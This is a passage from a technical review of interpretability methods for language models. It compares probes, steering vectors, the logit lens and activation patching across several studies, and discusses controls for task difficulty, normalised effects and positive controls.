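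A single test had only about a 20% chance of detecting a 2.5-point improvement. Liu calculates that if there were a real improvement of that size, the chance of all 29 results coming out near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. But the tests share questions and use related vectors, so they are far from independent, which makes the evidence weaker than this figure suggests.

Liu explains the failure with a specificity ratio. Besides overthinking, Liu labels errors of fact and errors of logic, and for each of the three kinds takes the vector from the average error to the average correct answer. The specificity ratio is the share of a vector's squared length outside the direction common to all three. The ratio was only 0.119, so most of what separates overthinking from correct answers also separates the other errors from correct answers. Adding the common direction lowered accuracy by 12.1 points, even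 though it points towards correct answers.

The ratio for refusal was 0.999, and Liu suggests that a high ratio may predict successful steering. The comparison can't show this, because the common direction comes from medical errors, which have little to do with refusal. Almost any direction unrelated to those errors would have a ratio close to 1, including a random direction that doesn't change the model's behaviour.

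The erasure test is more informative. Removing the part of the activation along the overthinking direction corrected 131 answers and made 177 correct ones wrong, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Removing ten random directions raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Removing the overthinking direction therefore seems to do more harm than removing a random one, though ten random directions give only a rough baseline. Liu offers two explanations that fit equally well. The direction may overlap with computation the model needs, or it may itself be part of correct reasoning. A version of the test that accounted for variation within the classes lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

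Timing may also explain why steering failed. A probe for overthinking scored 54.4%, where chance is 50%, at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The signal is clearer at the end of the response, when it is too late to change the answer. Each question also needs a different correct answer, which one fixed vector can't supply, just as a vector for solvable positions couldn't determine which move the ChainSearch model should make.

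An edit that adapts to each activation might do better. Liu trained a small nonlinear network to make such edits, and it raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. The improvement would be significant if this were the only test (p = 0.025), but the study tried many interventions.

### Which parts of a probe the model uses

Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe into features and found that the model also uses some of them, while others matter mainly to the probe. Removing 54 of the shared features flipped 27% of answers. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13%, while removing 16 probe-only features flipped 6% and mostly changed the probe's own score.

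The difference was smaller when the features were chosen on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Removing shared features then flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones, so the probe-only features also affected the model's answers.

The effect of the shared features was also mostly in one direction, with 86 of 90 flips going from "True" to "False". The prompt had told the model to answer deceptively, and removing the features didn't make its answers more accurate. This looks more like a push towards "False" than a change in which statements the model represents as true.

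Part of the mismatch comes from ranking features by the probe's weights alone. A feature with a large weight has little effect if it is rarely active. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activity into account, removing the top 16 features flipped 17.6% of answers, up from 6.1%.

### A state that is both readable and writable

Linear probes can often read which language a model is using, and this state is also easy to write. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) switched the output of seven models from four families between English and Chinese. For each layer, Srivastav took the 150 directions along which activations vary most and picked the one that best separated the two languages.

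Adding this direction at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B raised the share of Chinese characters in the output to 99.4%. A random vector of the same length raised it to only 2.7%. The best layers differed between models and language pairs, and steering towards English worked over a wider range of settings than steering away from it. In Qwen3.5-9B, 82.5% of attempts to steer from Chinese to English succeeded without making the text repetitive, compared with 6.6% from English to Chinese.

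Strong edits in the last quarter of the network often caused repetitive or otherwise broken text. On 200 science questions, a moderate edit made Qwen3.5-2B reason in Chinese 98% of the time and lowered its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%, mostly because some responses had no valid final answer. A strong edit always produced Chinese but never a valid answer.

Srivastav also removed the language direction while the model was writing Chinese. This had little effect in most layers, but in the last one it reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 17.6%. Srivastav doesn't take this as proof that the model needs the direction to represent language. The model has to write in some language, and English may be its default.

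Language may be easier to steer than correctness because every sentence needs the same change. With edits of equal size, Srivastav's direction switched English to Chinese in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the mean difference, and Chinese to English in 47.5%, compared with 25.2%. This doesn't directly contradict Sadeghi and Becker, who compared edits with equal side effects and didn't test directions like Srivastav's.

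### Steering without a readable answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf reports the opposite case, where steering works even though the logit lens doesn't reveal the answer. The study covers 12 tasks, such as antonyms, plurals and capital cities, in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The function vector for each task is the average activation on prompts with five worked examples minus the average on prompts without them.

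Nadaf counts steering as successful if accuracy exceeds 10% at the best layer and strength. The lens counts as successful if, at its best layer, it ranks the first token of the correct answer in the top ten on more than 10% of prompts. There are 72 combinations of task and model.

| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not find the answer | 10 | 1 |

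Nadaf had expected more cases in which the lens finds the answer but steering fails, but their number depends on how accuracy is measured. The stated rule uses average accuracy over eight prompt wordings, while the published counts match accuracy on the best wording. Using the average with the same lens scores raises the number of these cases from three to eight and lowers the number of reverse cases from ten to nine. Three of the eight involve reversing the sentiment of a sentence, for which the lens score is based on an easier two-way choice. Another table in the paper lists 14 cases in which steering succeeds without a readable answer, and a corrected version of the lens explains only one of them.

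Some cases are still far from any cut-off. For capital cities in the base Llama model, steering reached 88% accuracy with the best wording, while the lens found the answer in at most 5.6% of prompts. But Nadaf applied the lens to prompts without steering, where the model named the right capital only 8% of the time, so he was usually looking for an answer that the model wasn't going to give. And the function vector sets the task of naming a capital, which is a different state from the capital itself.

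Nadaf also applied the lens after steering, and it still found the capital in at most 7.8% of cases. At the last layer, the lens reading is close to the model's prediction for the next token, so the steered model must usually write something else before the capital. Steering counts as correct if the capital appears anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens reading covers only the first. This difference in scoring could account for much of the gap. In the task of naming a word's first letter, which provides three of the ten cases, a search for a single letter can also match that letter inside an unrelated word.

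A nonlinear probe with a control task found the answer in five of the ten cases, so the activations contained information that the lens had missed. The other five may still be readable. Three involve the colours of objects, where the control probe did just as well because there are few possible colours. Another involves synonyms, where the probe has to produce words that were rarely or never answers in its training data. The same kind of probe scored zero on capitals in the base Gemma model, even though the lens found 93% of them.

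### What the model could already do

One of the biggest differences between models was in naming a word's category, or hypernym, such as "animal" for "dog". Average steering accuracy was 0.085 in the base Llama model and 0.902 in the base Gemma model. With five worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was similar, at 0.09 and 0.92. Taking the worked examples as the reference intervention, the normalised effects are about 0.90 in Llama and 0.97 in Gemma, so the function vector raised accuracy nearly as much as the examples did in both models. Llama's figure is very rough, because the examples raised its accuracy by only 0.05.

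Across tasks, accuracy with steering correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with accuracy without it. Nadaf concludes that function vectors redirect abilities the model already has, but the correlation is weak evidence for this because a vector that did nothing would produce a correlation of 1. In Nadaf's tables, unsteered accuracy correlates with the *gain* from steering at only about 0.36 in the base Llama model and close to zero in the base Gemma model. However, tasks with high initial accuracy have less room to improve, which lowers these correlations.

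Function vectors seemed to affect Mistral differently from Llama and Gemma. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, the function vector raised the lens's success rate on object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Llama and Gemma, it hardly changed the success rate on tasks where steering had worked although the lens couldn't read the answer. Nadaf suggests that function vectors write answer information directly into Mistral's activations but change how Llama and Gemma process theirs. Mistral doesn't always fit this pattern, since its success rate on capitals rose by only 7.8 points. If Mistral more often gives the answer as its next token, the scoring alone could explain some of the difference between the families.

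### Reconciling the two results on the logit lens

Nadaf's results seem to conflict with Billa's finding in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* that the lens's accuracy predicts which concepts can be steered. But the two studies differ in several ways.

| | Billa | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Average for prompts with the target answer minus average for the others | Average with worked examples minus average without |
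| Intended change | Give one particular answer | Perform a task whose answer varies by prompt |
| Best layers | Late, such as 22 to 24 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B | Earlier, averaging about 11 of 32 in base Llama and 21 of 42 in Gemma |
| Measure of steering | Increase in the target token's probability | Whether the right answer appears, usually within five tokens |
| Lens finds the answer if | It ranks first | It is in the top ten |
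| Cut-offs | Lens accuracy below 0.05 predicts failure, above 0.1 likely success | 0.10 for both the lens and steering |

The intended change and the layer probably matter most. A vector added near the end of the network has to favour the right token directly, which is the kind of alignment the lens measures. A function vector added earlier can affect how later layers process the prompt, and it can't favour a single token because the right answer differs between prompts. When Nadaf applied the model's output step to the function vectors, the top tokens were mostly unrelated to the answers, even for vectors with more than 90% accuracy. Liu's overthinking vector also produced unrelated tokens, but it didn't work. This check therefore doesn't distinguish vectors that steer from those that don't.

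Nadaf's cut-offs also hide a relationship between the two scores. Tasks with a higher lens score tend to have higher average steering accuracy. The rank correlations are between 0.62 and 0.84 in the six models, leaving out sentiment reversal because of its different lens score. This is fairly close to Billa's result, although each figure comes from only 11 tasks. With the cut-offs, steering succeeded in 95% of the cases where the lens found the answer and 91% of those where it didn't, because the 10% cut-off for steering is so low that almost every case passes.

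Much of this agreement could come from what the models can do without steering. Using the gain in accuracy instead of the final accuracy lowers the correlation from 0.78 to 0.41 in the base Llama model and from 0.69 to 0.55 in the base Gemma model. A high lens score is a reasonable sign of high accuracy under steering, but a low score doesn't rule out high accuracy. In four of Nadaf's ten cases, the lens score was below 0.05 even with the easier top-ten rule. Billa's guideline would have predicted failure in those cases, at least if it applied to function vectors.

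Neither study tests both kinds of vector on the same tasks. Both used Llama-3.1-8B, so a direct comparison could add answer vectors and function vectors at every layer of that model and measure the same margin for each. It would need to apply the lens at the token just before the answer, wherever the answer appears. It would also need to limit the vectors' size, since Shih and colleagues found that function vectors worked only when they were far larger than natural differences. Behaviours such as refusal have no single correct token. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) adapts Billa's measure to refusal by checking for a fixed set of tokens that indicate refusal or compliance.

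## How to separate representation quality from task difficulty

Task difficulty complicates any comparison of edits across tasks, because it can affect the representation and the edit at the same time.

For example, the model gets fewer long robot routes right without any edit, and even a perfect edit to the heading helps little if the model makes a mistake in a later move. Long routes usually also have more moves before the edited one, so the heading is harder to compute and the activations may represent it less reliably. If the edit works on 80% of short routes and 20% of long ones, the difference could come from how well the activations represent the heading, from mistakes in later moves, or from both.

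### Difficulty in the activations

Activations also carry information about how hard a problem is. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained a linear probe to predict the labelled difficulty of mathematics problems from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. As the labelled difficulty increased, the probe's predictions rose and the accuracy of the models they tested fell.

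In *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) translated about 4,000 competition problems from English into 20 other languages and found the same signal. Their difficulty labels come from how often people solve each problem. In four Llama and Qwen models, predicted and labelled difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.85 when probes were trained and tested in the same language, and 0.76 to 0.78 when they were tested in a different one. These figures are slightly inflated because they come from the best layer for each pair of languages.

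A steering vector built from right and wrong answers can easily pick up this signal. In an invented example, a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard ones with 30% accuracy. Its right answers come from 90 easy and 30 hard questions, so 75% of them are easy. Its wrong answers come from 10 easy and 70 hard questions, so 12.5% are easy. Even if the activations differ only in difficulty, the steering vector is

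average for right answers − average for wrong answers = 0.625 × (average for easy questions − average for hard questions)

This vector would look like a correctness direction because calling every easy answer right and every hard one wrong is accurate 80% of the time. But adding it would only move the activations towards those of easy questions. That might still help, since Civelli and colleagues cite earlier work on English problems in which steering along a difficulty direction reduced hallucination. Such an improvement would not show that the edit had set a state of being correct.

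One remedy is to take the difference separately at each level of difficulty and average the results. Another is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same question, but this works only for activations from the response. At the last token of the prompt, the activation is the same in every attempt, so a vector from that token can capture only differences between questions.

It is less clear which parts of a model control the difficulty signal. Lee and colleagues scaled a few attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B to make problems look easier. The difficulty predicted by a probe trained on separate data fell by 0.135, but it fell by 0.370 when they scaled random heads.

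### Dividing the gain by the headroom

The normalised effect accounts for some of the differences in task difficulty because it divides an edit's gain by the headroom, which is the difference between the unedited score and the reference score. In the invented results below, the reference score comes from a prompt with five worked examples.

| Invented task | Accuracy without edit | With edit | With reference | Gain | Headroom | Share recovered |
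|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurals | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| Synonyms | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| Translation | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.2 |

The edit helps more on plurals than on synonyms, but on both tasks its gain is the same share of the gain from worked examples. The smaller gain on synonyms is therefore no reason to think that the edit sets the synonym task less completely.

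Synonyms and translation have the same accuracy before and after the edit. But the examples raise translation to 0.90, so the model can translate, and difficulty doesn't explain why the edit reaches only 0.26. The problem must be in the edit or in the representation where the researcher made it, but we can't tell which from these numbers.

The reference score for synonyms may be low because finding synonyms is hard for the model, or because five examples are too few for it to form a clear representation of the task. In the second case, dividing by the headroom would wrongly count a weak representation as task difficulty.

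The reference isn't an upper bound either, because it is the result of one particular intervention. Steering with COMPASS slightly outperformed its reference, step-by-step prompting, on one of the two tasks. If a stronger reference, such as ten worked examples, raised accuracy on synonyms to 0.50, the same edit would recover 0.16/0.40 = 0.4 of the headroom instead of 0.8.

The share is unstable when the headroom is small. Suppose a researcher tests 200 prompts, and accuracy is 0.88 without an edit, 0.89 with it and 0.90 with the reference. The edit recovers half the headroom, but one more correct answer with the edit would raise the share to 0.75. If the reference had instead got three fewer prompts right, the headroom would have been 0.005 and the share would have been 2. On the translation task, one more correct answer with the edit would change the share by less than 0.01.

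Researchers can reduce this problem by setting a minimum headroom in advance and calculating a confidence interval for the whole ratio. To combine tasks, they can divide total gain by total headroom, which is more stable than averaging the tasks' shares. In the invented example, this gives 0.56/1.30 = 0.43 rather than the average share of 0.6, because translation has the most headroom and so counts most.

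*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) corrects probe scores in a similar way. While Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions, probes predicted which option it would mention next and which it would finally choose. For the next mention, the probes were 23 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common letter, and for the final choice they were 63 points more accurate. Dividing each margin by the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy gives 0.32 and 0.87.

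The final choice still looks much easier to read, but this is partly because it stays the same throughout a response, while the next mention keeps changing. Guessing the best single letter for each question would always be right for the final choice but only 57.7% of the time for the next mention. Headroom adjusts for the starting score, but the remaining improvement can still be harder to achieve in one task than in another.

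### Keeping the state fixed and changing the task

A researcher can also design the prompts so that an easy and a hard version of the task share the same representation. Attention carries information only forwards, so two robot prompts that are identical up to the edited move have identical activations at that move, whether two moves follow or twenty. Any measure of representation quality at that token therefore gives the same result for both. If the edit works less well with twenty moves, the cause lies in what comes after the edited move.

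The reverse design keeps the remaining moves the same and varies the moves before the edit. A weaker effect then suggests that the representation is the cause, though this evidence is less conclusive because later tokens can still attend to the longer history.

The first of these designs requires the extra moves to come after the edited token. In Shih and colleagues' walks, the model reads the whole list of moves before it writes any states, so a longer list could change the activations at every state.

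Tasks used to compare different kinds of state, such as a heading and a running total, should have the same number of possible answers, the same answer length in tokens and the same number of steps after the edit. Billa's families of questions with two possible answers control for some of these features. Each answer should also appear equally often in each position, since a preference for one label can otherwise look like a difference in difficulty.

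### The same question in different answer formats

If a model gives the wrong answer in one format and the right answer in another, it probably has the information it needs. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested this with questions about cause and effect in stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. In nine models, a linear probe at the last token of the prompt recovered the answer that fits the story at least 97% of the time. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

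Ding and Zhang also asked three of the models to choose between two arrows, one pointing from the first event to the second and one pointing in the opposite direction.

| Model | Accuracy, yes or no | Accuracy, choice of arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45% | 95% |

In this comparison, the right answer was always "yes" in one format and always option A in the other, so a model that chose A every time would also score 100% in the second format. Another test shows that Qwen2.5-7B doesn't choose A regardless of the options. When option A was "Yes, c causes e" and option B was "No, c does not cause e", A was again always right, but accuracy stayed below 40%. The model might still prefer A when the options are arrows, which could be tested by swapping the arrows.

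Choosing an arrow may also be an easier task. In the smoking example, the arrow runs from smoking to cancer, as common sense would suggest, and the only unusual part of the story is that smoking prevents cancer. A model could miss this and still choose the right arrow.

Another problem is that the probe's label, which marks whether a question asks if c causes e or if e causes c, partly coincides with the form of the question, as Ding and Zhang acknowledge. They therefore built six controlled sets of questions, in which two events might be directly linked, share a common cause or merely occur together. In Qwen2.5-14B, the probe and the model's yes-or-no answers were both right on all of these questions, so there is no gap between them on the questions that provide the best evidence for the probe.

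Ding and Zhang also tried activation patching on 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered wrongly. They replaced the activation at the last token with one from a donor question that the model had answered correctly, usually one with the same causal structure. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 for random donors. However, they patched the output of the last layer, after which little computation remains except the output step. The patch therefore copies the donor's answer, which is sometimes also the right answer to the original question. It can't show whether the model could have used its own state for that question.

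### The same task in different versions of a model

Comparing versions of one model keeps the task the same, as in the training experiment by Shih and colleagues. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with versions of them that had been trained further. One task was to judge whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true.

Laubrock scored the answers with a version of d′, which measures how well the model's preference for "true" over "false" separated true statements from false ones. A score of 0 means chance performance, 1 means the model correctly ranks 76% of pairs of one true and one false statement, and a negative score means it tends to rank them the wrong way round. The highest possible score was 4.54.

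| Model and type of statement | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, negated statements | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus 1.5, negated statements | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2, varied facts | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Apertus 1.5, varied facts | 1.95 | 1.41 | 1.64 |

On the varied facts, the base models' answers were fairly close to the probe in accuracy, and fine-tuning on example responses changed them little. These answers seem to be limited mainly by the information the models contain. On the negated statements, the probe was perfect while the answers were poor, and fine-tuning greatly improved the answers. The base models had the information at the last token but didn't use it properly.

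Laubrock used model stitching to find out where in the model the improvement arose. Stitching joins the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, which works here because both versions developed from the same weights. In Apertus, replacing the first 8 layers of the fine-tuned model with base layers left the improvement intact. Replacing the first 12 removed most of it, and replacing the first 16 removed all of it.

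Laubrock also patched activations from one version into the other on the same prompt and divided the resulting change by the difference between the two versions, which gives a normalised effect with the other version as the reference. In OLMo 2, patching the fine-tuned model's activations at the statement alone transferred 82% of the improvement at layer 12. In Apertus, patching at the statement never transferred more than 23%, while patching the tokens after it transferred 96% at layer 10.

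A perfect probe score can be misleading, as the result for OLMo 2 shows. Fine-tuning changed how the model represents the statement, as well as how it uses that representation. A probe trained on statements without negation ranked the negated ones the wrong way round in the base model (−1.28) and the right way round after fine-tuning (0.69). The probe at the last token couldn't reveal this change because its score was already at the maximum, which suggested that the representation was fine and that the model only had to learn to use it.

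The percentages transferred also need careful interpretation, because a stitched or patched model can score outside the range of the two versions. In another task, Apertus had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a textbook summary. Its score was 0.43 before fine-tuning and −0.04 afterwards. Combining the first 8 fine-tuned layers with base layers above them gave −0.50, about twice the change that fine-tuning produced. At the maximum score, by contrast, a small disruption may not lower the score at all.

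Further training can also show whether a model is able to learn a task. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on general conversations, after which it scored −0.30 at recognising AI-written news. Adding about 2,000 correctly labelled examples to the same training raised the score to 4.28, while adding examples with random labels gave 0.13, so the task was not too hard for the model. But the correctly labelled examples also lowered the score on short chat messages from 0.04 to −0.58, because the features that mark AI-written news don't mark AI-written chats in the same way.

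The authorship task is less useful for judging representation quality because classifiers based on word frequencies matched or outperformed the probes. A good probe score on this task is therefore little evidence of anything the model has computed.

### Crossing models with tasks

A crossed study tests every model on every task. Researchers could then fit an equation such as

effect of edit = model average + task average + b × representation score + c × unedited accuracy + error

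The model average accounts for some models being easier to edit, and the task average accounts for some tasks being harder for all the models. The coefficient b then depends on whether edits work unusually well where a model represents a task unusually well. The effect should be measured as the gain from the edit, since Nadaf's results showed that accuracy after steering largely follows accuracy before it.

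Unedited accuracy is in the equation to allow for tasks that are hard for one model in particular. But including it can remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure, because a model may have low unedited accuracy precisely because it represents the state badly. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that

unedited accuracy = representation quality − difficulty

effect of edit = representation quality − difficulty

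Improving the representation by one unit increases the effect by one unit, so the true value of b is 1. But the two right-hand sides are identical, so unedited accuracy predicts the effect perfectly and the analysis gives b = 0.

Leaving out unedited accuracy can cause the opposite error. If difficulty falls by half a unit for each extra unit of representation quality, the analysis combines the effects of better representation and lower difficulty, and gives b = 1.5. Researchers should report the analysis with and without unedited accuracy, but the true value of b won't always lie between the two estimates.

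Unedited accuracy is also a crude measure of difficulty. In the invented example, it is 0.10 for both synonyms and translation, even though the model does far better on translation when given worked examples. A better measure would not depend on how well the model forms the state. For the robot, researchers could state the heading in the prompt ("The robot is now facing east") and measure how often the model gets the remaining moves right. Human success rates are another option, though a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a model.

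A crossed study needs many models and tasks, and adding prompts can't make up for having too few of either. In a study of authorship, Laubrock compared six pairs of base and final models on three sets of texts, and the score fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Because these comparisons aren't independent, the main analysis used one average per pair, which gave a mean change of −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11) and a p-value of 0.012. A multilevel model of all 18 comparisons gave nearly the same mean change but a p-value of 0.003, which Laubrock considers too optimistic with only six pairs.

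On a synthetic puzzle, Han and colleagues' probes decoded the next option Qwen3.5-4B would mention much better than its final answer. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen3-8B, they decoded the final answer better. Testing both models on both tasks could have shown whether the model or the task caused this reversal. The two models gave almost the same result at one layer on the multiple-choice questions, but some of the probes for the next mention failed to train on the puzzle in both models. Without usable puzzle results, the experiment can't show that the task caused the reversal.

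### Why a failed edit needs a positive control

When an edit has no effect, the method may not work in that model, at that layer or at that strength. A positive control rules this out by showing that a similar edit can succeed under the same conditions.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid where it had to pick up a key and unlock a door. A probe used up to 12 tokens at the end of the model's reasoning so far to predict how strongly the model favoured one move over the others. The rank correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used only length. They then edited the activations at those tokens to make the model choose a different move.

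| Edit | Model chose the intended move |
|---|---|
| Adding a steering vector for the move | 3.6% |
| Adding a random direction of the same size | 3.6% |
| Copying a small subspace from a donor | 0% |
| Copying the whole activations from a donor | 20.8% |

Editing the text had a much stronger effect. Adding a sentence that recommended the model's second-choice move made it switch to that move in 62.5% to 100% of cases, depending on how strongly it favoured its first choice. Adding a neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

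The text edits show that the model's move could still change, and the whole-activation patch shows that these tokens have some influence on it. But neither shows that adding a single direction at these tokens can change the move. Okcu and colleagues know of no steering direction that could serve as a positive control for this model, so they don't conclude that the representation is irrelevant.

The probe and the edits also concern different variables. The probe measures how decisive the model is, while the edits are meant to change which move it prefers. A direction that separates hesitation from confidence needn't separate left from right, so the steering vector's failure is only weak evidence that a readable state can't be written.

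In the puzzle experiment, Han and colleagues checked whether their steering method could change an answer at all. They moved activations in layer 20 along the gradient of a probe, with a step 0.4 times as long as the activation. Doing this at the position where Qwen3.5-4B gives its answer should have made the model choose a different option, but it changed none of 400 answers, so the true rate of changed answers is very probably below 1%. Because the check failed, Han and colleagues drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

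In a follow-up, they replaced the whole activation just before the model mentioned one option with the activation from just before it mentioned another.

| Replacement activation | Next mention is the other option | Next mention is the original option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99.8% |
| From just before the other option | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| From a random position | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| From another mention of the original option | 0.6% | 98.2% |
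| Original plus noise of matched size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The swap therefore changes which option the model mentions next, and the effect depends on which option the donor was about to mention. Han and colleagues note that this is close to expected, because an activation just before a word has to contain what the model needs to write that word. That makes the swap weak evidence about decisions but a good positive control for patching at that layer.

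The swap isn't a positive control for the failed steering, because the steering used a different kind of edit and aimed to change the final answer. The swap changed the final answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without it. The most useful control would add a vector of similar size at the same layer and token to change something that responds to steering, such as the output language. If that worked, a failure to change the answer would be better evidence about the answer's representation or the chosen direction.

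A probe that finds nothing needs the same kind of check. In the puzzle, a probe for the final answer scored 22.1% just before the model mentioned a wrong option, where chance was 18.6%. To test whether the probe could have detected the answer, Han and colleagues added the right option's vector to the activations. Adding it at a tenth of full strength raised the probe's accuracy to 31.7%. The probe would therefore have detected a signal of that kind and strength, but the model might encode its answer in another form.

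### Reading the results together

Four tests can narrow down why an edit has little effect. They check whether a probe with suitable controls can read the state, whether a donor patch makes the next step follow the donor's state, whether a vector has the same effect as the patch, and whether the model then completes the task. The table combines their results and assumes that each type of edit has passed a positive control at the same layer and token.

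| State readable? | Donor patch works? | Vector works? | Task then solved? | Likeliest reading | What this cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model represents the state well, and both edits set it | Both edits push the output directly |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The remaining task is too hard | The new state fades, or the edits disrupt later steps |
| Yes | Yes | No | Only with the patch | The vector is a poor edit | No single direction works for every input |
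| Yes | No | No | No | The model doesn't use the state at this place | The model uses a copy elsewhere, or later layers restore the old state |
| No | Yes | No | Only with the patch | The probe is too simple or has the wrong labels | The patch transfers the donor's answer or another difference between the prompts |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | Yes | The vector pushes the output without setting the state | The vector sets a state that the model normally spreads over several tokens |
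| No | No | No | No | The model represents the state poorly or not at all at this place | The state is at another layer or token, and the task may also be too hard |
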